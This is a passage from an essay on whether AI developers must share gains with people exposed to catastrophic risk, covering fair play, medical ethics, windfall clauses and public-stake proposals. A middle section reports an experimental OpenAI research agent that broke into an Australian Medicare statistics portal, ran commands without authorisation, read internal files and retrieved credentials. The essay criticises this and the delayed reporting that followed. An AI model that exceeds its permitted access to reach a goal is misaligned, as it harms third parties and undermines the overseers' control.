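- the common stock of knowledge on which inventors draw
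- the injustice of the rules of the world economy

None of the five grounds depends on risk, which appears only at the end as a further ground. If this account is right, a developer can't count everything it gives the farmer as compensation for the risk. Similarly, repaying someone $100 you owe them doesn't entitle you to drive recklessly past their house. To justify the risk, the developer would have to give her more than she could claim from a perfectly safe technology. Nobody has worked out how much that is, and some of the five grounds support larger claims than others. The claim from human rights, for example, ends once people's basic needs are met.

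### Promises, timing and safety budgets

The exposed person gets her share only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Dividing by 0.99, the chance of survival, already allows for this. At a 1% risk, the adjustment adds less than two days to the half-year, and at 25% it adds more than four years. The formula makes her prospects fair, but if the catastrophe happens, everyone dies uncompensated. A payment due in advance, whatever the outcome, would at least reach people before any catastrophe.

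If a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered virus, kills the farmer and not the founder, the gains may still arrive, but the farmer won't be alive to receive them. At best, her family would receive them.

A more practical worry is that the developer will break its promise. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will keep its word, the promised gain has to be twice as large, about a year of life, to leave her no worse off. At a 10% chance, it has to be five years. Delay also increases the compensation she needs. If the money starts only after ten years, she needs a raise of nearly 8% for the remaining 40 years instead of 6% for 50. Some AI companies and founders have pledged to give away part of their gains, but she should heavily discount a pledge that the company can rewrite when it becomes profitable.

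Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the histories of obstetric forceps and the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Doctors adopted the instrument widely only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated a similar one in 1723. Volvo filed an open patent for its seat belt in 1959, so that every car maker could use the design without paying. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo gave the benefit away at the start, so nobody had to trust it to share later. An AI company can't always do the same, because publishing a dangerous model would also spread the danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that developers of such technologies could share tools or services instead.

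The remaining objection is that the money would do more good if developers spent it on making AI safer, and often it would. In the earlier example, $20 billion of extra testing cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would also halve the gain each person needs in return for the risk, and so halve the $600 billion a year for the poorer half of humanity. On those numbers a company should test first. Beyond some point, further testing would cost more than it saved, and sharing would be the better way to deal with the risk that was left.

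Safety work and benefit-sharing also compete less than the objection suggests. Developers have to pay for safety work before they release a model, while most of the gains to be shared would come years later. If the share grew with the remaining risk, companies would even have a reason to reduce that risk, which a fixed percentage of profits would not give them.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

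Conversely, a developer might argue that because the farmer already benefits from AI, perhaps through a better weather forecast, she ought to accept her share of the risk.

This resembles the principle of fair play, which some philosophers use to explain why citizens should obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* traces the classic version to H. L. A. Hart in 1955, in which people who accept restrictions under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls later called this obligation the duty of fair play. A passenger who rides the tram without a ticket while others pay breaks this duty, even if the trams run just as well.

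The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes Nozick's best-known objection, a story about a public address system. Some neighbours set up loudspeakers and assign each of the 365 people in the neighbourhood one day to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You never agreed to this, but you have sometimes enjoyed listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you surely don't have to give up your day.

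Suppose the loudspeakers also have a 1% chance of starting a fire that kills the whole neighbourhood. If enjoying the music doesn't oblige you to spend a day telling stories, it can hardly oblige you to accept the risk of fire.

Defenders of fair play reply that Nozick picked a trivial benefit. A. John Simmons, a critic of fair play, argues that people who merely receive a benefit, without accepting it, owe nothing. George Klosko disagrees, and his version is the most useful to a developer because it doesn't require people to have accepted the benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets three conditions: the good must be worth the recipients' effort, it must be something everyone presumably needs for a satisfactory life, and the benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed. Clean water meets the second condition and a cure for malaria might, but a chatbot probably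 doesn't.

Frontier AI currently fails the fair-distribution condition, because everyone bears the risk of extinction while a few people hold most of the shares in AI companies. Developers would therefore have to share the benefits before they could ask anyone to bear the burden, even on the version of fair play that suits them best. Hart's principle also covers only people who restrict their own conduct under common rules, and companies racing to release models do little of that.

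On Simmons's account, people who use AI every day could come under an obligation if they think its benefits are worth the burdens and know that those benefits come from a cooperative scheme. But he doubts that many citizens see public services this way, because they think they have bought them with their taxes. A subscriber probably thinks the same about a chatbot, and owes the company $20 a month. Even people who benefit from a practice might have done better under another, such as building the same models more slowly, and they can press for it without violating fair play.

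The principle applies more naturally to the developers themselves. Nozick's neighbour hears the loudspeakers whether he wants to or not, whereas AI companies collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that this active use creates a duty to return material benefits to everyone. They consider the objection that fishers, small children and people on remote islands contributed nothing to AI. They reply that benefiting everyone is the best practical course because nobody can trace who contributed what. A critic could say that this reply makes the claim universal only for convenience. The girl in Azerbaijan, however, has a claim based on her exposure to the risk even if she contributed nothing.

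### The comparison with medical research

Medical research has long exposed some people to risk to gain knowledge that mostly helps others, so its rules are a natural model for AI development. The best known are in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024.

The revised Declaration allows research on particularly vulnerable groups only if it responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. For example, a drug company shouldn't test a medicine on poor villagers and then sell it only in rich countries. Before a trial starts, sponsors and researchers must also arrange for participants who still need a beneficial treatment to get it afterwards, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

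Much of this also applies to frontier AI. Like the villagers, the farmer in Malawi is exposed to a risk from which richer people expect to gain most. A company that follows the Declaration has to decide who will provide the treatment before it knows whether the drug works. An AI company could likewise commit to sharing benefits before it releases a model, instead of deciding what to give after it has made a profit.

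Unlike AI development, medical trials require the consent of the people they put at risk. Adults who can decide for themselves may take part only if they agree after learning about the risks, and they can leave at any time. Access to the treatment is in addition to their consent and doesn't replace it. The Declaration of Helsinki therefore supports the view that sharing benefits is necessary to justify exposing people to risk, but not that it is sufficient. Trials also need approval from an independent committee, while frontier AI companies mostly don't, and a trial that goes badly normally doesn't affect people outside it.

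The rule for research on people who can't consent fits AI more closely. They may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves no more than minimal risk and burden. A 1% chance of death isn't minimal, so under this rule a small child could be exposed to that risk from frontier AI only if the child were likely to benefit personally, which is close to the test of individual gain. Adults who can't refuse the risk might ask for at least the same protection. But the rule was written for studies with a limited number of participants, where a committee can exclude a child without stopping the study, and no child can be excluded from a risk of extinction.

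Medicine hasn't fully worked out how to deliver promised benefits either. The Publication Plan's *redefining research ethics for a fairer future* (2025) reports criticism that the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki doesn't address how to ensure that participants and their communities benefit from research. If sponsors can fall short with a few hundred identifiable patients and a known drug, it will be harder to hold AI companies to a promise made to eight billion people about products that don't exist yet.

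## Proposals to share the gains from AI with the public

Companies and politicians have proposed several schemes for sharing the gains from AI, and a few have begun to give something away. To help justify exposing people to the risk of a catastrophe, such a scheme should be large enough, reach everyone exposed, start early and give people some say over that risk.

### Profits above a limit

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues described the best-known voluntary scheme in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). A company that signs the clause promises in advance to donate part of any profits so large that it could earn them only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The donations would be used to benefit humanity broadly, and especially to reduce any harm from the AI that produced the profits.

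The obligation rises in steps, like an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues measured profit against world output, so that the thresholds grow with the economy, and offered this schedule as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume that the world produces about $120 trillion a year:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Part of this slice to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
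| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1% of the $80 billion above $120 billion, or $800 million. At $2 trillion it would owe about $171 billion, which is $21 for each person in the world. Only a few companies have ever earned $120 billion in a year. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares.

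The windfall clause would be a contract, so a court could order a company that had signed it to pay. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way in case taxes capture too little of a monopoly's profits, and as a means for a company to show that it is serious about the common good. A company gives up little by signing while such profits seem remote, but it gives up more once investors start to pay for the chance of them, as they now do with OpenAI and Anthropic. The best time to ask companies to sign may therefore have passed. No frontier company appears to have signed.

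### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI built a similar limit into its ownership. It began as a charity in 2015 and set up a company in March 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

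In May 2025 Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. The restructuring that October removed it. Investors and staff now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 26% stake. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

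Which arrangement gives the charity more depends on how well the company does. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that all the caps together had come to $500 billion:

| Total value OpenAI creates for its owners | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
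| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity gained in ordinary outcomes but gave up most of its claim on extraordinary ones. People exposed to a catastrophe may see some money sooner, but they would have the strongest claim to a large share in the extraordinary outcomes, because an AI company worth $10 trillion has probably built something very powerful.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the change and obtained conditions. Under one of them, the foundation appoints the company's directors, so the charity still has formal control. The people the cap was meant to benefit had no vote, and members of the public generally can't sue over how a charity manages its assets.

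The foundation has said it will spend $25 billion, mainly on curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks. But it has given away very little so far, and it holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company has delayed its stock market listing, which makes those shares harder to sell.

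### Gifts from founders, staff and companies

Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The founders' stakes are worth about $120 billion, so 80% would be $96 billion, or $12 for everyone on Earth. Musk and Altman have both signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by very rich people to give away most of their money.

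Nobody can make a founder keep a pledge of this kind. Shares that an employee has already transferred to a charitable fund are more secure, because the employee can't take them back.

Giving everyone $12 wouldn't help anyone much, and donors can do far more good by choosing whom to help. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, a tenth of the $96 billion would save nearly two million people, though the price would surely rise with so much money. This is a good reason to prefer targeted giving, but most of the people exposed to the risk would then receive nothing and have no claim to anything.

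On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would place 5% of its shares in a Public Benefit Fund if its shareholders agreed, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Thanks Elon Musk for His 'Incredible Generosity'* (2026). At the price of the November share offering, that stake is worth between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on which of the company's two valuations is used. Anthropic would own the fund outright and could use it for donations or for payments to groups it selects. The board could choose to add another 2% whenever the company's value rose 50% above certain thresholds.

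Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI company xAI, replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He then promised one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America. In late November, SpaceX added a share for every active Trump Account, a government-backed savings account for children. The company planned to transfer its shares in December, and Musk planned to transfer his in June 2027, when he becomes free to do so (Pointer, 2026, *SpaceX, Musk Pledge To Donate Shares To Every Trump Account*).

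The Standard's *Musk says every child in the US will get two SpaceX shares* (2026), a Reuters report, values the gift at about $18 billion for 72 million children, or $255 for each child who receives both shares. SpaceX is issuing new shares for its half, so its other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. It is unclear whether children whose parents never activated an account will get anything, or how shares in a single company would fit tax rules that generally limit the accounts to broad index funds.

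A child needs eight and a half extra months of life to make up for a 1% risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and the average American consumes about $60,000 a year, those months would be worth roughly $250,000, a thousand times as much as the two shares. SpaceX creates only part of the risk, but even a fifth of that sum would be $50,000.

### A public stake by agreement

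OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes, among other policy ideas, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning that as machines do more of the work, income goes to their owners, so people who now live on wages need to own part of them too. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, cites reports that OpenAI might donate shares to start the fund.

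Altman first took the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS relayed by Fortune (2026). The White House talks centred on companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns funding public purposes such as dividends for all American households. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, one speaker wondered whether Altman mainly wanted to befriend Trump or win government contracts. The terms matter more than the motive, but a company that gives shares to its regulator may well expect something in return.

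Trump has spoken warmly of the idea but has not settled on a form. In June he said a government stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). The headline of Hale (2026) quotes another of his remarks, *'It would make 'em rich'*. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). The term usually means giving people assets in advance so that they receive the income as owners.

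TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* cites a report that Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). When Musk promised SpaceX shares in October, Trump thanked him for giving every American child "a piece of the American Dream", as Mint's *Trump thanks ‘legendary’ friend Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX shares* reports. By late November, no frontier company seems to have given the government any shares.

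Even if a signed agreement gave the federal government shares in AI companies, the public might not receive any money. The government already owns shares in more than a dozen companies, and according to an article in Fortune (2026), income from such holdings returns to the government with no specific use. Unless Congress passed a law specifying how to use it, the income from AI shares could be spent on anything.

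### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robots to give the Treasury half its equity. It would apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as to OpenAI.

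Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would halve. The rule applies to every class of shares, so the government would apparently get a share matching the single special one through which Anthropic's founders control their company. A company with other lines of business would first have to separate them from its AI work within 90 days.

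A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The president would choose its members from lists provided by congressional leaders, with at most four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The directors the commission picked would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Other shareholders couldn't sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit.

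Sanders's bill is the only scheme that would give the public real power over the risk. Sanders says in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans must be able to slow AI down. With half the votes, the commission could block a company's plans, though it couldn't pass its own if all the other shareholders opposed them. But the bill forbids the commission to use its shares in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. That rule is a sensible guard against price fixing, but it might also stop the commission from making all the companies test their models for longer, and a delay at one company would leave most of the risk in place.

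Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes an annual dividend of 5% of the fund's value, but the bill only authorises that spending, so Congress would have to vote for it each year. The payments also could not force the fund to sell shares. Unless the commission chose to sell, the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends, and most large technology companies pay out less than 1% of their value a year. At 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 for each American.

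Enforcement against the companies is stricter. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%, and one that moved abroad would still count as American if the same people owned it or ran it mainly from the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies might challenge the law as unconstitutional, though they may never need to. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing, and it was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

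### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Sanders estimated the fund at $7 trillion at the valuations of June 2026. If it earned and paid out 4% a year, that would be $280 billion:

| Who shares the money | People | Yearly payment each |
|---|---|---|
| US residents | 340 million | About $820 |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $35 |

At Sanders's 5% the figures would be about $1,030 and $44.

A payment of $820 would raise the spending of an American who spends $60,000 a year by 1.4%. By the same conversion, it would offset an extinction risk of about 0.23%, if that person gained nothing else from AI. For the farmer in Malawi, $35 would raise spending by 3.5%, enough to offset a risk of about 0.6%. Dividing the money among everyone in the world would therefore do more for her than the US-only version would do for an American, but neither payment would offset a 1% risk.

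### What Americans think of the transfer

*What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,690 American adults between June 18 and 29, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. The survey asked about proposed legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The quoted wording is from Verasight's published description and may not match the survey question exactly.

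Verasight randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. When the question didn't mention Sanders, 69% supported the transfer, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. When it named him, 64% did, including 48% of Republicans. Only about 845 people saw each version, so the overall difference of five points could be chance.

As described, the question mentions a benefit to the public but no cost. Nobody seems to have told respondents that pension funds would lose half their holdings in these companies, or that the government would sit on the boards. Support would probably fall if they heard the arguments against the proposal. The survey also included only Americans, who would own the fund. People elsewhere bear the same risk of extinction and might have asked why they would not own a share.

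The same respondents cared even more about controlling AI. Verasight found that 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of an AI system that posed a risk, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models.

### Objections to a public stake

A government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to want it to grow fast. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government would gain by helping the company grow, and calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations.

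The project with a 1% chance of a $50 trillion pandemic shows how much a stake could matter. It would gain the company $100 billion. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so if the deaths fell evenly, their part of the expected loss would be about $21 billion. If the gain were ordinary profit, federal corporate tax at 21% would bring the government the same amount. Owning half of what was left would bring it almost $40 billion more. A government that cared only about its own citizens and its own budget would then clearly favour a project with an expected cost of $500 billion to the world. (Gains to users, which could be large, would make it keener still.)

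Until 2010, one US agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's money from offshore oil drilling and oversaw its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government split these jobs between separate agencies because they conflicted. Sanders's commission would also have both jobs, although its duty to promote public safety would help limit the conflict.

Other critics expect the opposite. The American Action Forum argues that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and could deprive people of new products. Both fears can't come true at the same time, but which one does might depend on who is president. A slower pace is bad for customers and patients, but it may be what people exposed to AI's risks want.

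Payments from shares also depend on how well the companies do. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002. If AI shares fell as much, the yearly $820 would drop to $180. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public wouldn't lose money even if the bubble burst. Taxpayers would have no investment to lose, because they wouldn't have bought the shares, but a family that relied on the payment would still lose most of it.

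Profits can also stay low while AI does a lot of harm. If AI took many people's jobs and fierce competition kept its price near cost, the public would hold shares in companies that earned little, and those companies would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. Customers would share in the gains through cheap AI, but people who can't get online would benefit little.

Sanders's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska's oil deposits existed before any company came, lay largely under state land, and couldn't be moved. An AI company's value depends on engineers who can move and investors who can put their money elsewhere. A founder who expects to lose half of a successful company may not start one, or may start it abroad.

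Sanders replies that AI also draws on a public resource, the common stock of knowledge that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. That seems right, though companies don't use up knowledge as they use up oil. His argument supports sharing the gains more widely than his bill would. The bill's findings say that wealth built on humanity's knowledge "must benefit humanity", but all the payments would go to people in the United States.

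A 50% stake is also unusual. TAG24 notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, may hold at most 10% of any listed company. A smaller stake would deter fewer founders and give the government less reason to favour speed, but it would pay less and carry fewer votes.

### How the schemes score

Nobody knows when a catastrophe might come, so "early" here means that people could receive something within a year or two, even if AI never makes huge profits.

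| Scheme | Does it reach everyone exposed? | Does it pay early? | Does it give them a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Possibly, since the money is for humanity broadly | No | No |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Possibly, through the charity | No | No, though the charity controlled the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | Possibly; the foundation chooses | A little so far | No, though the foundation appoints the company's directors |
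| Founders' and staff pledges | No; donors choose | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No; the company chooses | Perhaps, if shareholders agree | No |
| SpaceX shares | No; American children only | Yes, but they can't withdraw before 18 | Hardly any |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No; American citizens only | Unknown | Not as proposed |
| Trump's voluntary stake | No; Americans at most | Unknown | Only if the shares carry votes |
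| Sanders bill | No; Americans only | Partly, if Congress votes for payments | Yes for Americans, through the commission |

The last column is the easiest to improve, because a say over the risk doesn't require ownership. Airline regulators, for example, oversee safety without owning the airlines. If one agency could stop a release and a separate fund held the money, the conflict over speed would be weaker. It would be weaker still if the fund owned shares across the whole stock market, which would rise if AI made the economy more productive, whichever company built the models.

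Reaching everyone is harder because governments spend money on their own voters, not because the sums are too small. If the $280 billion a year from Sanders's fund went only to the poorer half of humanity, each person would get $70. The farmer would need about $60 to offset a 1% risk, so she would come out slightly ahead, but the average person in that half would need about $140.

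## What is owed to countries that take no part in development

Sanders's fund and the SpaceX shares would go only to Americans, although a catastrophe caused by an American company would also kill Australians and Malawians. Only a few countries have a frontier AI company, and people everywhere else have less power to respond to an unfair risk.

Australians cannot vote in the United States, so they can vote only for politicians who would regulate what OpenAI does or sells in Australia. If the company became very profitable, most of the corporate tax would go to the United States, while Australia would collect little beyond its 10% sales tax, or $2 on a $20 subscription. People injured in other countries might have to sue in an American court. Many countries that take no part in development are also poor, so they have fewer hospitals, less money for relief and fewer engineers who could repair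 a hacked power grid.

Australia is a mild case. It has no frontier AI company, but it is a rich American ally with a capable intelligence service, and its ministers can get a meeting with Sam Altman. Even so, it had trouble finding out what an OpenAI agent had done to one of its websites.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI trains its models to do research by giving them detailed questions to answer from published statistics. In June 2026, one task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI gave the task to an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the usual safeguards.

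The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a portal run by the agency Services Australia, which holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read internal files and wrote a small test file. The portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle people's claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

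On November 23 the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the order of events:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
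| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The flaw stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet Altman and other technology heads. The trip apparently took place before OpenAI sent the email, when somebody at the company knew about the breach, though Altman may not have.

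OpenAI also wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and Gallagher's department repeated this in a briefing eight days later. By the end of September, OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The first account may have been an honest mistake, but Australia initially relied on the company that caused the breach to explain what had happened.

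OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel someone who stays in California. Kwon said the company had waited to understand the facts first, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, but said they would welcome a duty to do so (Reuters, via ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*).

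As a remedy, OpenAI offered the agencies technical support, help with Australia's cyber defences and a local task force with independent experts (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). It doesn't seem to have offered money. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Government sources had earlier thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law.

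Albanese himself called the direct consequences minor, so a large payment would have been disproportionate. The government's main response concerns future incidents. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. It will also consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The law is due in parliament in 2027.

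Rules about products sold in Australia would not have covered this breach, because OpenAI was not selling the model anywhere. The planned law will therefore have to cover what companies do abroad during training. Australia can put some pressure on OpenAI because the company has staff and customers there. A country where OpenAI has neither could pass the same law but would find it very hard to enforce.

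### Jonker's two constraints

*Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* (Jonker, 2020) is about companies and aid agencies that work in poor countries, but much of its argument also applies to AI development. For example, a factory owner decides whether the building has one emergency exit or two, and the workers' lives depend on it. Jonker uses the term "choice displacement" for cases like this, where the richer side has far more control over an outcome that matters far more to the poorer side.

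Jonker argues that average losses are a poor guide to what people may do to each other. Suppose someone is choking behind your front door. A rescuer could kick the door in, or blow it open with explosives and run a small risk of burning down your house. Even if the average loss might be the same, you may reasonably mind the small chance of losing your home more than the average suggests. People differ in how much they mind such risks, and Jonker thinks a decision should respect the attitudes of those who face them.

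His Participation Principle therefore gives people a reason to take part in a decision to the extent that three things hold:

1. The decision imposes some risk on them.
2. It is practicable for them to take part.
3. Their taking part will make the decision "properly responsive" to their own attitudes to risk.

Jonker leaves open what counts as adequate participation, and the principle gives nobody a veto.

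Sometimes people can't take part, or taking part doesn't work because they have reason to hide their real attitudes. A village that competes for a dam, for example, may pretend to be less worried about flooding than it is. For such cases Jonker adds a rule called the Vulnerability Veto. If one option imposes less risk on vulnerable people than another, the decision-maker should choose it, all else being equal. Vulnerable people are, roughly, those whom a setback could push into poverty. The decision-maker may still choose the riskier option if it promises greater benefits, so the rule doesn't give vulnerable people an actual veto.

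In the Medicare case, the key decision was to let an agent with reduced safeguards search the live internet. Australia had no say in that decision, and faster reporting than the email it got 83 days after the breach wouldn't have given it one. OpenAI couldn't have asked every website owner, but it could have let the agent practise on copies of public pages or on the sites of organisations that had agreed to take part. The task force and the planned independent checks come closer to participation, since they could affect how companies run their next tests.

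Jonker's principle concerns individuals, and a government may not share its citizens' attitudes to risk. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Their government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more influence over them. Like the village that wants the dam, the government has a reason to appear more willing to accept risk than its citizens are.

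The Vulnerability Veto adds little for Australians, since a hacked statistics portal would make hardly any of them poor. It matters more for the farmer in Malawi, where people might go without treatment if an agent looking for data on medicine spending disabled a clinic's computers. If two ways of training the model were equally useful, the rule would require the one in which the agent can't reach the clinic.

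Jonker's rule is weaker when safety costs money. If extra testing would lower the chance of extinction but cost billions, all else is not equal, and Jonker doesn't say how much extra benefit would justify the higher risk. He also explains the rule as choosing the option with the better worst case, but that doesn't help here, because extinction is the worst case however unlikely it is. His main wording, which tells the decision-maker to impose less risk, still favours the testing.

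### Duties across borders

Philosophers disagree about whether justice requires rich countries to share their wealth with the rest of the world. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment had tied countries into one scheme of cooperation, so John Rawls's principles for sharing wealth within a society should apply worldwide. On this cosmopolitan view, a farmer in Malawi has the same kind of claim to the gains from AI as a child in Ohio, even if AI is perfectly safe.

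Rawls himself disagreed. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he held that well-off peoples must help poor societies only until they can run decent institutions of their own. Thomas Nagel gave a different reason for limiting justice to fellow citizens in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to act in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. It has no such relationship with foreigners. So on Nagel's view, Malawians have no claim to the fair share of US tax revenue from AI that Americans can demand.

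Both Rawls and Nagel still accept duties to outsiders. Nagel thinks basic rights against violence, and the duty to rescue people from immediate danger, don't depend on sharing a state. A driver who crosses a border must be as careful with foreign pedestrians as with those at home. International law contains a version of this duty of care. In 1941, after fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in Washington State, arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be a source of serious injury to another.

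The duty not to endanger outsiders therefore holds whether or not justice requires sharing wealth with them. Thomas Pogge relied on a similar duty in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), where he argued that rich countries harm the poor by imposing unfair global rules. His critics reply that poverty has many local causes. That objection doesn't apply to extinction caused by AI, because nothing the farmer's own government did would have contributed to her death.

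People who limit justice to fellow citizens may also find it harder than cosmopolitans do to justify the risk to foreigners. If Americans and Malawians share no equitable social system, a company can't use Hansson's principle to justify the risk it imposes on the farmer. If they do share one, she is entitled to a fair part of its advantages.

A defender of the companies could answer that countries often endanger each other. Australia sells a great deal of coal, which warms the climate for everyone. Its pension funds also own shares in American technology companies, so Australians gain from AI as investors. These facts weaken Australia's complaint a little, but not that of Malawi, which emits very little carbon per person.

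The two views lead to different demands when the danger is small. A cosmopolitan would want the gains from a perfectly safe AI shared worldwide. On the narrower view, developers owe outsiders nothing for a safe AI, but owe them more as the risk grows.

### Money, access and the means to build

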